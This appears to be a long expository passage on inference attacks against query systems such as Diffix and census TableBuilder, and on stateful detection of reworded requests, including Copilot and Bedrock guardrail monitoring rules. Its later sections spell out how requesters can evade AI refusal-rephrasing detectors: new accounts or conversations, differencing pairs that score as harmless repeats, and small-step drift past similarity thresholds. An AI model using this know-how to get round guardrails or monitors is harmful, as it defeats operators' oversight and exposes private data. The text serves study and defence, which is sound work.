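If the noise seed came only from the query's text, a requester could add "age < 1000", then "age < 1001", then "age < 1002", get new noise each time, and average the answers.

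If the seed came only from the query set, all these versions would get the same answer, but Francis and colleagues describe another attack that would succeed. The requester asks how many people in computer science earn $100,000, and then how many men in computer science do. If the woman does not earn $100,000, both queries cover the same people, so they get the same noise and the answers match. If she does, the query sets differ and so does the noise. Any difference between the answers shows that she earns $100,000, so the requester doesn't need to know the true counts.

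Diffix therefore adds several layers of noise to each answer. In the 2017 design, each condition has its own layer, seeded from the column, the value and the operator, and one more layer depends on the set of people. Dropping "gender = 'M'" now changes the noise whether or not the woman is in the group, so a difference between the answers no longer proves that she is in it. Francis and colleagues simulated the attack for an attribute that half the population has. The attacker's confidence rose from 50% to between 60% and 66%, which they considered acceptable.

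The layers also partly serve as a normal form. Their sum is the same in any order, so reordering conditions doesn't change the total noise, and Diffix discards repeated conditions. It bans OR and also restricts ranges, because otherwise a requester could move the end of a time range by one second per query and get new noise each time. Ranges must have a standard width, such as 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20, and start at standard points. Diffix rejects any range much wider than the data, such as "age < 1000".

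Conditions with "not equal" remained. An analyst could still write "dept = 'CS' AND dept <> 'Maths'", whose second half excludes nobody.

### Using harmless conditions to read the noise

Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) attacked a later version of Diffix in *When the Signal is in the Noise*. That version added two layers of noise for each condition in a query, each with a standard deviation of 1. The static layer depended only on the condition, while the dynamic layer also depended on the set of people who matched the whole query. Diffix also suppressed counts of very small groups, using a cut-off that varied slightly between groups.

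Their first attack subtracts one noisy answer from another. Suppose the staff table has a yes-or-no column for earning over $100,000, and the requester knows that the department has only one woman. They ask two questions:

- How many people in computer science earn over $100,000?
- How many people in computer science who are not women earn over $100,000?

Both queries contain the conditions on department and salary, so the static layers for those conditions cancel. If the woman earns less than $100,000, the two query sets are identical and the dynamic layers for those conditions cancel too. Only the two layers for "not women" remain, and the difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. If she earns more, none of the dynamic layers cancel, so six layers remain and the difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.4.

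One such difference is weak evidence, but the requester can get more of them by leaving out a different known fact each time. The gap between the standard deviations in the two cases also widens as the requester knows more facts. With five, the standard deviation is either 1.4 or 3.5. On artificial data in which five facts identified everybody, this attack guessed a yes-or-no secret correctly 92.6% of the time. On four more realistic datasets, it was right only 64.0% to 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many of the queries covered too few people for Diffix to answer.

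The second attack, which Gadotti and colleagues call the cloning attack, uses conditions that exclude nobody. In the staff table, these could be "dept <> 'Maths'" or "dept <> 'History'", added to a query that already contains "dept = 'CS'". The requester asks the same pair of questions ten times, each time with different dummy conditions in both, and subtracts one answer from the other in each pair.

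If the woman earns less than $100,000, the two queries in a pair always cover the same people, so all the noise from the dummy conditions cancels and the ten differences are equal. If she earns more, the dummy conditions contribute different noise to each query, and the differences vary from pair to pair. The requester can therefore infer which is true from how much the differences vary. Because Diffix rounds its answers, Gadotti and colleagues put nine of the ten dummy conditions into every query, which makes the variation large enough to detect after rounding.

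The attack assumes that a set of facts singles out the target, and the requester can check this by asking how many people match all of them. If the answer is zero, Diffix has probably suppressed a very small group. The requester can therefore use the rule against small groups to find out which people are open to attack.

Gadotti and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 randomly chosen people from each dataset. Each secret was a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the person's income was above a threshold or whether a lender had approved their card application. The last column of the table includes people the attack skipped because it found no usable set of facts.

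| Data | Facts known about each target | Correct among people attacked | Correct among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census extract, 30,162 records | 10 | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| Credit card applications, 690 records | 15 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| US census extract, 199,523 records | 40 | 97.1% | 91.6% |
| Artificial phone records, 2 million people | 6 | 91.3% | 91.3% |

The attack did about as well when Gadotti and colleagues replaced the secrets in the first dataset with random values, so it doesn't work by guessing income from education or age. On that dataset it took a median of 304 queries per person and a maximum of 5,310, because it tried many combinations of facts. A shorter version picked one promising combination and never used more than 32 queries, so a daily limit of a few hundred would not have stopped it. It attacked 55.4% of people and was correct for 91.7% of those.

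Gadotti and colleagues ran these tests on their own reconstruction of Diffix, based on its published description, with an attacker who knew a good deal about each target. Aircloak, the company that sold Diffix, replied that real data rarely met the first attack's assumptions. Gadotti and colleagues later developed the cloning attack, which needs weaker assumptions and tests them automatically.

### Why removing the harmless conditions is difficult

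The obvious repair is to detect conditions that exclude nobody and ignore them. Gadotti and colleagues divide these conditions into three kinds, which need different knowledge to detect:

- "Age is at least 15", added to "age is 23", is redundant by logic alone.
- "Status is not retired", added to "age is 23", is redundant because people that young don't retire.
- "Age is not 15" is redundant in a database that happens to contain only adults.

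A program can catch the first kind if the query language is simple enough. Diffix's language had fourteen string functions and ten mathematical functions, so users could write the same condition in many ways. No program can recognise every equivalent pair once a language is rich enough (see the previous section).

For the other two kinds, the system could run each query with and without the condition and compare the results. This is slow and could leak information. If the system always drops "age is not 15", it adds less noise, and a requester who notices this learns that nobody in the database is 15. The same test could reveal whether a particular person has a particular attribute.

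Gadotti and colleagues suggested watching for suspicious sequences of queries, requiring users to log in, and slowing down or charging for queries. They acknowledged that a careful attacker could vary the queries and mix them with ordinary ones over a long period. They also suggested offering a smaller set of conditions that the system could check more easily, though this would make the system less useful to analysts.

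### A language with fewer ways to ask

Diffix's designers eventually cut its query language drastically. *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that accepts only the SQL keywords SELECT, FROM and GROUP BY, works on one table at a time, and returns only counts. An analyst can ask for the number of staff by department and gender, but can't attach conditions such as "age < 1000", "dept <> 'Maths'" or "not men".

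Analysts can still combine values into broader groups, such as ages into decades. For analysts the data owner doesn't trust, Elm allows only standard group widths, and text can be grouped only by its first few characters. Trusted analysts have more freedom, because for them the aim is only to prevent accidental disclosure.

Elm adds two layers of noise to each count, one seeded from the set of people and the other from the description of the group. Information can also leak when someone runs a query twice and leaves out one column the second time. If this would move everyone in a suppressed group into one other group, the change in that group's count could reveal them, so Elm merges the two groups in advance.

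Even in the smaller language, different descriptions can pick out the same group. If everyone in computer science works in the same building, and nobody else does, grouping by department and grouping by building produce a count of the same people. The noise layer for the description changes but the layer for the people stays the same, so averaging over many such descriptions would remove only the description layer. One of the attacks Francis and colleagues evaluate averages over queries that have different meanings but the same result.

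Francis and colleagues say they made the change for ease of use, not because of the cloning attack. Earlier versions had gained features, and then more defences as people found attacks, until data protection officers struggled to understand the system well enough to approve it. Elm drops many of the features that had made Diffix attractive, including joins between tables. Francis and colleagues rate its protection as weaker than strict differential privacy, which a later section covers, but say they know of no query or set of queries that defeats it in the mode for untrusted analysts.

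### Random keys on census records

Statistical offices had developed a different form of sticky noise. TableBuilder, an online tool from ABS, lets people design their own tables of Australian census data by picking categories from a menu instead of writing queries. Each person's record has a random key. For each cell of a table, the system combines the keys of everyone counted in it, uses the result to look up a small error in a stored table, and adds that error to the count. ONS uses a related method to make slight changes to some English and Welsh census counts.

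Two cells that count the same people get the same error, whatever the user called them and whichever table they appear in. This solves the problem of rewording, because the system never has to compare descriptions. But noise that depends only on which people are counted is open to the attack that Diffix's extra layers of noise were meant to stop. For example, if computer science has only one woman, and the count of high earners there differs from the count of men among them, she is a high earner.

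*QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) describes two published attacks that use this weakness or the limited size of the errors. If errors never exceed 2 in either direction, two errors can differ by at most 4, so a difference of 5 between the two counts proves that one contains an extra person. If the counts are equal, the attacker infers that the target is in neither.

These attacks require knowing enough to single somebody out. Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, found one that needs no knowledge of any individual. It asks many different questions whose true answers add up to the same number. Suppose a user wants the exact population of Redfern, a suburb of Sydney, and the tool offers ten age groups:

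1. Divide the age groups into two sets, for example people under 40 and everyone else.
2. Ask for the number of Redfern residents in each set, and add the two answers. The sum is the population plus two errors.
3. Divide the age groups in another way and repeat.
4. Average the sums.

If none of the age groups is empty, no two of these queries cover the same people, so each gets a new error. Ten groups can be divided in two in 511 ways. If the errors are whole numbers from −2 to 2, all equally likely, each sum has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging the sums from sixteen divisions reduces this to 0.5, as in the averaging attack at the start of this section, but without repeating a query. Denning had described the same approach in 1980, explaining that a requester could estimate the number of women by adding the count of those under 20 to the count of those aged 20 or over, then splitting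 them some other way.

The user can find a count too small for the tool to show by running the attack once with the small group and once without it, then subtracting the results. This also distinguishes a true zero from a count that the tool has replaced with zero. A count of one can then identify a person to anyone who knows a little about them.

Asghar and Kaafar tested the attack on an interface built on the same method, using invented data and a US census extract. For ethical reasons, they did not run it on real census data. When errors were at most 2, the attack recovered all 107 counts in the invented data exactly with 400 queries per category, and 104 of them with 100 queries. In the US extract, where errors were at most 5, it recovered the number of people at about 93% of the 111 ages with 500 queries per age.

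Keeping the size of the errors secret does not help much. The numbers of men and women in an area should add up to the total, so any mismatch comes from the errors in those three counts. Over many areas, the largest mismatch approaches three times the maximum error. About 200 queries revealed a maximum error of 5 with a probability above 95%.

### What would it take to stop the splitting attack?

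Asghar and Kaafar prove that errors with a fixed maximum must eventually fail against this attack. To withstand t queries, the maximum error has to grow at least in proportion to √t, so withstanding four times as many queries requires doubling it. A system that answers unlimited queries cannot keep increasing the error and stay accurate. Limiting queries could work in principle, but with errors of up to 2, the limit would have to be well below 100 queries per count.

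Another option is to reuse the same noise, so that the total for Redfern is always the sum of the noisy counts for its age groups. Splitting the groups differently would then reveal nothing new. But the errors would add up in a large total, so an honest user who wanted only the population of Redfern would get a less accurate answer.

Diffix's layers of noise resist the basic attack better, though they add more noise to each answer. Every answer about Redfern includes the noise for the condition "suburb is Redfern", and averaging doesn't remove that layer. But Gadotti and colleagues showed that subtracting the answers to two queries that share a condition can remove its layer.

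ABS acknowledged that the attack applied to TableBuilder. It told Asghar and Kaafar that it planned to limit the number of queries per user and make users apply again once they reached the limit, give unregistered guests only highly aggregated data, and monitor usage logs. Asghar and Kaafar thought tighter access was an improvement, but doubted that anyone could say how many queries were safe or recognise the attack in a log. A list of counts by sex and age looks like ordinary research, and an attacker could spread the queries out or divide the age groups into three sets instead of two.

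### Searching for attacks automatically

Experts worked out all of these attacks by hand, which can take months for a single system. Creţu and colleagues built QuerySnout to find attacks without knowing how a system's noise works. It needs a copy or reconstruction of the system's software so it can test queries on its own data.

QuerySnout searches for a set of queries, typically 100, whose answers together reveal a yes-or-no secret about one person. It begins with random sets. For each set, it creates many databases in which the target's secret is randomly yes or no, protects each with a separate copy of the system, and collects the answers. It then trains a machine learning model to predict the secret from those answers. For the next round, it keeps the sets that allow the best predictions and adds altered versions of them, with some queries copied or their conditions changed. Copying a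 query and then changing it slightly tends to produce pairs of nearly identical queries, which most of the manual attacks rely on.

Creţu and colleagues tested QuerySnout on models of TableBuilder and an older version of Diffix, using three public datasets. They considered an attacker with similar data from other people, and a much stronger one who knew the whole database except for the target's secret. QuerySnout matched or beat the best attacks by experts in both cases. With the weaker attacker, it seemed to find the same weaknesses as the experts and exploit them more effectively. The tests covered only people whose known attributes were unique in the data, and they did not include Elm.

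QuerySnout did not need dummy conditions or any other rewording. For each known attribute, a query could require the target's value, exclude it, or ignore the attribute. With five known attributes and one secret, that makes 3⁶ = 729 possible queries, each of which can be written in only one way. A system could recognise every repeat by comparing the text, and the attacks would still work because they combine answers to different queries.

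## How do systems match a new request to earlier ones by similarity?

Unlike simple SQL queries, the ordinary sentences people send to chatbots have no normal form, so systems usually detect reworded repeats by scoring how similar two requests are. If the score reaches a set level, called the similarity threshold, the system treats the requests as the same.

Security teams can already copy rules that do this. In May 2026 David Alonso released CopilotAdversarialParaphraseLoop, a rule for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, and KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* page prints it in full. The rule doesn't block anything. It searches a week of the assistant's activity log and lists suspicious conversations for someone to review:

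1. Find refusals by looking in Copilot's replies for any of eight phrases, such as "I cannot assist" or "policy prevents me".
2. List the words of four or more letters in the refused prompt, counting each word once.
3. Do the same for every later prompt from the same user to the same agent in the same conversation, up to 15 minutes after the refusal.
4. Divide the number of words that the two prompts share by the number of different words in both together. Keep the later prompt if the result is at least 0.4.
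5. Report the refusal if at least three later prompts remain.

The score in step 4 is the Jaccard similarity, which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical lists. Suppose Copilot refuses "What is the total salary of women in computer science?", which contains six words long enough to count. Some later prompts would score as follows:

| Later prompt | Shared words | Different words in both | Score |
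|---|---|---|---|
| What is the total salary of computer science staff who are not men? | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
| How much does the female computing lecturer earn? | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| What is the total salary of everyone in computer science? | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
| What is the total salary of the men in computer science? | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |

The rule catches the "not men" version but misses the question about the lecturer, a request for the same salary in entirely different words. The last two prompts make up the differencing attack. Both score well above 0.4, but the rule would report nothing because it requires three similar prompts and the attack needs only two. It also misses anyone whose first or second rewording succeeds.

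The rule also can't connect a refusal to a prompt in a new conversation, and it misses refusals that use none of the eight phrases, such as "I'm afraid that isn't something I can share". It recognises only the letters a to z, so it finds no words in a prompt written in Russian or Greek. It can report honest people who rephrase a badly worded question three times within 15 minutes.

### Counting denials instead

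Elastic, a security software company, publishes simpler rules for AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. *Unusual High Denied Topic Blocks Detected* (2024) raises an alert when a company's guardrail blocks a user more than five times in an hour for raising banned topics. *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* looks for more than three failed attempts by one user to reach a model they may not use. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* raises an alert at a user's second violation of any kind within an hour.

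None of these rules compares the wording of requests, so they work in any language, and a requester can't lower the count by choosing different words. They also take each denial from a field in the log instead of relying on phrases in a reply. But the count rises only when a request is denied. If the guardrail blocks someone once and their reworded request then succeeds, their count is one, which is too low to trigger any of the three rules. The rules also can't distinguish six blocks on unrelated topics from six attempts at one secret.

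Elastic lists new model deployments and tests of updated policies as likely causes of false alarms in its denied-topics rule. For the denied-models rule, it asks analysts to consider whether the user has misunderstood the policy or the policy is too strict. A count of denials can't distinguish these cases, so a person has to read the prompts.

### Storing, scoring and acting

Alonso's rule is a simple case of stateful detection, which judges a request against a stored history of earlier requests, and not by itself. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe the parts that such systems share. In outline, the system does the following with each request:

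1. It reduces the request to features, such as a list of words.
2. It compares these features with those of earlier requests and calculates a score.
3. It adds the new features to the store.
4. If the score passes the threshold, it acts, for instance by rejecting the request or closing the account. Otherwise it answers.

The features a system compares determine which changes to a request it ignores. Word lists still match when the words are reordered, but not when the request uses different words. The main alternatives are hash fingerprints and embeddings.

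A hash is a number that a computer calculates from some data. The same data always give the same hash, and almost any change gives a completely different one. A hash of a whole request would therefore recognise only exact copies. A fingerprint consists of many hashes, each of a small piece, so that a small change alters only some of them. Here are two rows of eight pixels, with a brightness between 0 and 255 for each:

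- **Earlier image:** 12, 60, 61, 130, 210, 215, 90, 40
- **New image:** 15, 63, 60, 180, 212, 214, 92, 41

Every brightness value has changed. The system first sorts them into bands of 50, so 0–49 becomes 0, 50–99 becomes 1, and so on. The rows are now 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 3, 4, 4, 1, 0, which differ in one place. The system then hashes every run of three neighbouring values. Three of the six runs in each row include the value that differs, and the hashes of the other three match. If the threshold were two matches, the system would treat the images as versions of the same picture.

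An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text or image so that similar items lie close together. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but an invented example with two shows how the comparison works:

| Request | Embedding | Distance from the refused request |
|---|---|---|
| What is the total salary of women in computer science? (refused) | 0.2, 0.9 | |
| How much does the female computing lecturer earn? | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.14 |
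| When does the library close? | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.06 |

The distance is the length of the straight line between two points. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would match the question about the lecturer, which scored zero on word overlap. The match depends on the model having learned that the two sentences are related. Even then, a short distance doesn't establish that they ask for the same thing, as the next section explains.

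### Near-identical pictures

Researchers have tested stateful detection most thoroughly on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Attackers try to make adversarial examples, pictures changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the classifier give the wrong label. Attackers who can't see inside the classifier usually submit thousands of slightly different versions of a picture and learn from the labels that come back. Each version looks harmless by itself, as each permitted query does in a differencing attack.

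Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used this repetition to detect the attack. Their detector stores an embedding of every picture an account submits. The embeddings come from a neural network they trained to give similar numbers to a picture and its shifted, rotated or brightened copies. For each new picture, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier ones and averages their distances. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the ordinary pictures in their training set would trigger it.

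The measure of success was how many accounts an attacker would lose. One standard attack needed about 14,700 queries to produce a single adversarial example, and the detector caught it 288 times. Another needed about 325,000 queries, and the detector caught it 6,377 times. Both work out to one detection every 51 queries, which is as fast as the design allows, because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures and clears its history after each detection.

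Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and disguised each picture before sending it. The most effective disguise succeeded 76% of the time and triggered an average of 97 detections. A simpler detector that compared pixels directly caught the same attack 12 times, so attackers needed about eight times as many accounts against the embedding.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) objected in *Blacklight* that closing accounts achieves little if an attacker can open new ones and continue where the last one stopped. Blacklight therefore keeps a single history for all users and rejects pictures that match earlier ones without closing anyone's account. A false alarm is less serious as a result, because an innocent user loses one answer instead of an account.

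Blacklight uses hash fingerprints like the one in the example. A small colour picture contains 3,072 numbers, which give 3,053 overlapping runs of 20. Blacklight hashes each run together with a secret random value and keeps the 50 that come first in numerical order. Without the secret value, an attacker can't calculate the hashes, so they can't tell which parts of the picture the 50 represent. If more than 25 of the 50 match those of any earlier picture, Blacklight rejects the new one.

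In tests with five kinds of attack on four image collections, Blacklight usually detected the attack within two to seven pictures, though detecting one slow-moving method took 19 to 48. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures. When it rejected every picture it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues ran the same attacks against the 2019 detector, assuming that the attacker changed accounts. That detector flagged less than 2% of the attack pictures, and between 78% and 100% of the attacks succeeded.

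### What a rejection tells the attacker

In 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt to such defences can defeat them. They tested four, including Blacklight and the 2019 detector. The best adapted attacks succeeded almost every time against all four, even the strongest, which attacks had hardly ever beaten before. The success rate also stayed high against several modified versions of the defences.

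Matching by similarity has an inherent weakness, because a defence has to act on its decisions and the requester can see how it acts. The requester learns that a request was too similar to an earlier one when it is rejected or their account is closed, and that it wasn't when they get an answer. These reactions gradually reveal the similarity threshold, just as a query auditor's denials reveal facts about the data.

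Chen and colleagues had considered this leak. They kept their embedding model secret and estimated that each closed account would reveal about 5.6 bits of information about the model. They suggested waiting before closing an account, to hide which query triggered the decision. In one version, the service would wait until the account's query count reached the next power of two. This would limit the leak to about 4.4 bits per account, but attackers might then need only half as many accounts.

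### Catching more attacks means more false alarms

A looser threshold would catch requests just outside the current one, but it would also match more innocent requests. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved an upper limit on how many attack queries a defence can detect at a given false alarm rate.

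The simplest case is easiest to follow when each request is a single number. The system treats two requests as the same if they round to the same whole number. Ordinary requests cluster around whole numbers, with one cluster at each, and a false alarm occurs when a request is so far from the centre of its cluster that it rounds to a neighbouring whole number. The attacker adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to an ordinary request. The system misses the new request if it rounds to a different whole number from the original.

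Let f be the false alarm rate and p the probability that the random change is larger than 0.5. A share 1 − f of ordinary requests round to their own whole number. A request exactly on that number is the hardest to move out of its range, and even then a share p of the changes do so. The system therefore misses at least p × (1 − f) of the attacker's requests, which gives

detection rate ≤ 1 − p × (1 − f)

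| Standard deviation of the attacker's changes | Highest possible detection rate with 1% false alarms | With 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.9% | 44.5% |

The size of the changes affects the limit far more than the false alarm rate does. A tenfold increase in the false alarm rate raises the limit by less than six percentage points in every row.

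For requests made up of many numbers, the published formula raises p to the power of how many there are. A picture has thousands of numbers, so the limit is almost 100% and the formula hardly restricts a real classifier. Hooda and colleagues also prove a more general version for systems that measure distances between features, in which the limit falls when ordinary requests lie closer together. This could be a problem for a company chatbot, whose users ask about the same few subjects, such as pay, leave and current projects.

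Their experiments are stronger evidence that the trade-off matters in practice. They tested Blacklight and PIHA, another fingerprint-based defence, at many thresholds on random samples of up to a million pictures. In every setting, detecting more attack queries meant more false alarms, and the trade-off worsened as the attacker varied the pictures more.

### Comparing whole sequences

The defences above judge a new request by how close it is to its nearest neighbours. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the pattern that all the requests form together. The system builds a graph in which each query is a point linked to the most similar earlier queries. An attack tends to grow like a tree, with a burst of queries around one picture, then another burst around a slightly different picture. Ordinary queries form scattered, irregular clusters.

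One defense uses a quick statistical check to discard most ordinary queries, then a graph neural network to examine the pattern formed by the rest. The adaptive attacks of 2023 succeeded 4.08% of the time against it, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, and its false alarm rate was 0.04%. An attacker can make each query different enough from the others to pass a similarity threshold, but hiding the overall pattern of a search is harder.

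The method relies on attackers needing many queries. Someone who rewords a refused question to a chatbot may succeed on the second attempt, leaving only two points, too few to form a tree.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a way to loosen the similarity threshold without causing too many false alarms. Their example of legitimate use is a security camera that sends thousands of almost identical pictures of the same corridor, which any detector that relies only on similarity will mistake for an attack.

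One two-stage system first groups similar pictures by their fingerprints. Fast measures like fingerprints only approximate the similarity a defender cares about, and an attacker can exploit the difference. To make that difference harder to find, the system adds secret randomness to the rounding and to the choice of pieces.

The second stage examines the classifier's confidence in its label for each picture in a group. In an attack, each picture depends on the responses to earlier ones, so the confidence drifts over time. With camera pictures, it varies without a trend. The system applies a standard statistical test for such dependence once a group contains at least 15 pictures.

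Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of an attack with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. These are the average results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Detector | Attack queries detected | Innocent pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, settings tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage system | 100% | 6% |

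The 42% is far above the 0.1% that Blacklight's designers measured, mainly because this test included so many camera stills. The tuned version avoids the false alarms but misses almost half of the attack. The two-stage system avoids most of this trade-off by using a second kind of evidence, but it reacts more slowly, needing an average of 45 queries on ImageNet to identify an attack, while Blacklight needed two to seven for most attacks. A guardrail that gives each request a risk score might provide similar evidence, but Lee and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

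### Whose history should the system search?

Alonso's rule searches one conversation, the 2019 detector searches one account, and Blacklight searches the requests of all users. A narrow history is quick to search and rarely matches strangers' requests by accident, but a requester can escape it by starting a new conversation or account. Losing 97 accounts is a serious setback if each needs its own credit card, but a minor one if each needs only an email address. Feng and colleagues call the 2019 detector trivial to break because they consider extra accounts cheap. Someone rewording one refused question needs only a second account to avoid a search limited to the first.

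Searching everyone's history solves this but raises the number of false alarms. Suppose two unrelated requests have a one in ten million chance of passing the threshold. A request compared with 1,000 earlier ones from the same account then has a 0.01% chance of a false match, while one compared with ten million from all users has a 63% chance. Blacklight's low false alarm rate was measured on test collections of 10,000 to 50,000 varied pictures, and a busy service could receive millions of queries a day. The usual response is a stricter threshold, which misses more rewordings.

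A shared history also has to be quick to search. The 2019 detector's search time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries, while Blacklight's stays almost constant because it looks up hashes in a table. Li, Shan and colleagues estimate that fingerprints for a million pictures need about 2 gigabytes, but Blacklight still clears its store about once a day. They calculated that an attacker who paused after each rejection until the next reset would need about three years. That delay would deter someone who needs thousands of queries, but a person with one refused question could ask it again the next day.

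Keeping requests for longer creates a privacy problem, which Chen and colleagues give as one reason to store embeddings instead of pictures. But even a system that stores secret hashes can reveal information through its decisions. If it rejects a person's very first request because of a shared history, that person learns that somebody else recently asked for something similar. In a small company, this could be enough to reveal that a colleague had been asking about a particular salary.

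An image classifier should give everyone the same label for the same picture, but an access control system may need to give a payroll manager an answer that it has refused somebody else. If the system rejected every request that resembled a refused one, one employee's refused request could block the manager's. To prevent this, the system would have to check the manager's permissions first, or compare requests only among people with the same permissions.

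A compromise is to combine the histories of accounts whose users appear to be working together, as British authorities may do when adding up the cost of freedom of information requests. This requires separate evidence of a connection, such as a shared payment card or device. Two colleagues who divide up the questions in person may leave no such evidence.

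## Why is similarity a poor test of equivalence?

If requests A and B are for the same thing, and so are B and C, then A and C are too. Similarity above a threshold lacks this property, called transitivity, because A can be similar enough to B, and B to C, without A being similar enough to C.

Most systems that compare texts use cosine similarity. They treat each embedding as an arrow from a common starting point and take the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the embeddings of texts A, B and C point at 0, 25 and 50 degrees. The cosine of 25 degrees is 0.91 and that of 50 degrees is 0.64, so with a threshold of 0.9, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C.

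A stricter threshold shortens the steps but doesn't remove the problem. If A and C each have a similarity of at least t to B, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2t² − 1, which is 0.62 for a threshold of 0.9 and 0.96 for a threshold of 0.99.

### Drifting away in small steps

A requester can use this to move away from a refused request a few words at a time. Four steps of 22.5 degrees, each with a similarity of 0.92 to the one before, can end at a right angle to the starting point, where the similarity is 0. What happens on the way depends on which requests the system compares:

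- If it compares new requests only with the original refused one, a wording at 50 degrees gets through, even if it still asks for the secret.
- If it also compares them with everything it has refused since, it refuses and stores the request at 25 degrees, then refuses the one at 50 degrees for resembling that, then the one at 75 degrees. It ends up refusing requests that have nothing to do with the original. If all users share one history, somebody could do this on purpose to block a colleague's ordinary questions.

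Sorting requests into fixed groups, such as one group for every 30 degrees, makes the test transitive. But requests at 29 and 31 degrees then fall into different groups, although their similarity is 0.999. No choice of groups avoids this, because if every pair of close neighbours shared a group, chains of small steps would join all requests into one group.

Real sentences are not spread evenly in every direction, so a requester may have to try several wordings to find each step. The system's refusals show which wordings failed.

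### Both errors in the staff table

The requests "Total salary of the department" and "total salary of the department's men" share five of six words, a word overlap of 0.83, if "department's" counts as "department". Yet subtracting the second answer from the first gives the salary of the only woman in computer science. If the system has already answered one of these requests, a similarity detector may treat the other as a harmless repeat. In a differencing attack, the most dangerous pairs of requests are often the ones that differ least, so a high similarity score is no evidence that the second answer is safe.

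"The woman's salary" and "the pay of employee 4417" refer to the same figure if 4417 is her staff number, but they share only the word "the", so their word overlap is 0.14. "The library's opening hours" also shares only "the" with "the woman's salary", and its overlap is slightly higher, at 0.17. Any threshold low enough to catch the reworded salary request would also catch the library request.

An embedding would do better than word overlap here, because "salary" and "pay" have similar embeddings. But the link between the woman and the number 4417 is only in the staff table, not in either text.

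In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) study caches that reuse stored answers, but their argument applies to any similarity threshold. If a request is at least as similar to one that needs a different answer as to one that needs the same answer, every threshold that accepts the correct match also accepts the wrong one. They add that embeddings are compressed versions of texts, so they can't contain more information than the texts about whether two requests match, and they may contain less. A better formula for comparing embeddings can't recover what the compression lost. In the case of employee 4417, even the full texts are not enough to tell whether the requests match.

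### Negations and swapped roles

People can often reverse an instruction by changing one word, but may restate it in mostly new words. A similarity score based on wording therefore tends to rate the reversed instruction as closer to the original than the restatement.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check that an AI agent system used to decide whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same as the original. The check raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms, even for one that replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

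A higher threshold would not have helped much. The 56 harmful rewrites scored between 0.83 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. Even with a threshold chosen after seeing the results, the share of harmful rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones passed averaged at most 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The check did worst on changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should".

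Embeddings can still detect negation. In Frias's texts, reversed instructions had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while full restatements had about 0.06. When reversals were compared with paraphrases of equal overlap, the two best of nine embedding set-ups scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. But the best threshold depended on the amount of word overlap, and an attempt to adjust for this failed. A rule combining cosine similarity with word overlap scored 0.75 on the texts Frias used to fit it, but 0.53 on texts from a separate writing session. The test sets are small, with ten pairs in each category, and only one person labelled them.

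Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on 29 embedding models in *Sentence Smith*. Their program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph, and writes a new sentence from it. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" might become "The tiger bites the snake". They then checked whether the original was closer to a true paraphrase or to the changed sentence.

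| Change | Changed sentence at least as close as the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 31% |
| Add a negation | 29% |
| Swap two roles | 21% |
| Leave out a detail | 10% |
| Use a more general word, such as "animal" for "snake" | 9% |

Two annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. The models did much better on paraphrases that closely followed the original's wording than on those that used different words, as a requester trying to avoid detection would.

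Long sentences make small changes harder to detect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two versions of a sentence about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". The similarity rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated.

### Numbers

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two possible answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers might be "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". The models should have placed the question closer to the 20% answer. Averaged across number formats, they chose correctly 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did best on numbers such as 0.5 and 0.8, at 62%, and did no better than chance on four-digit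 whole numbers.

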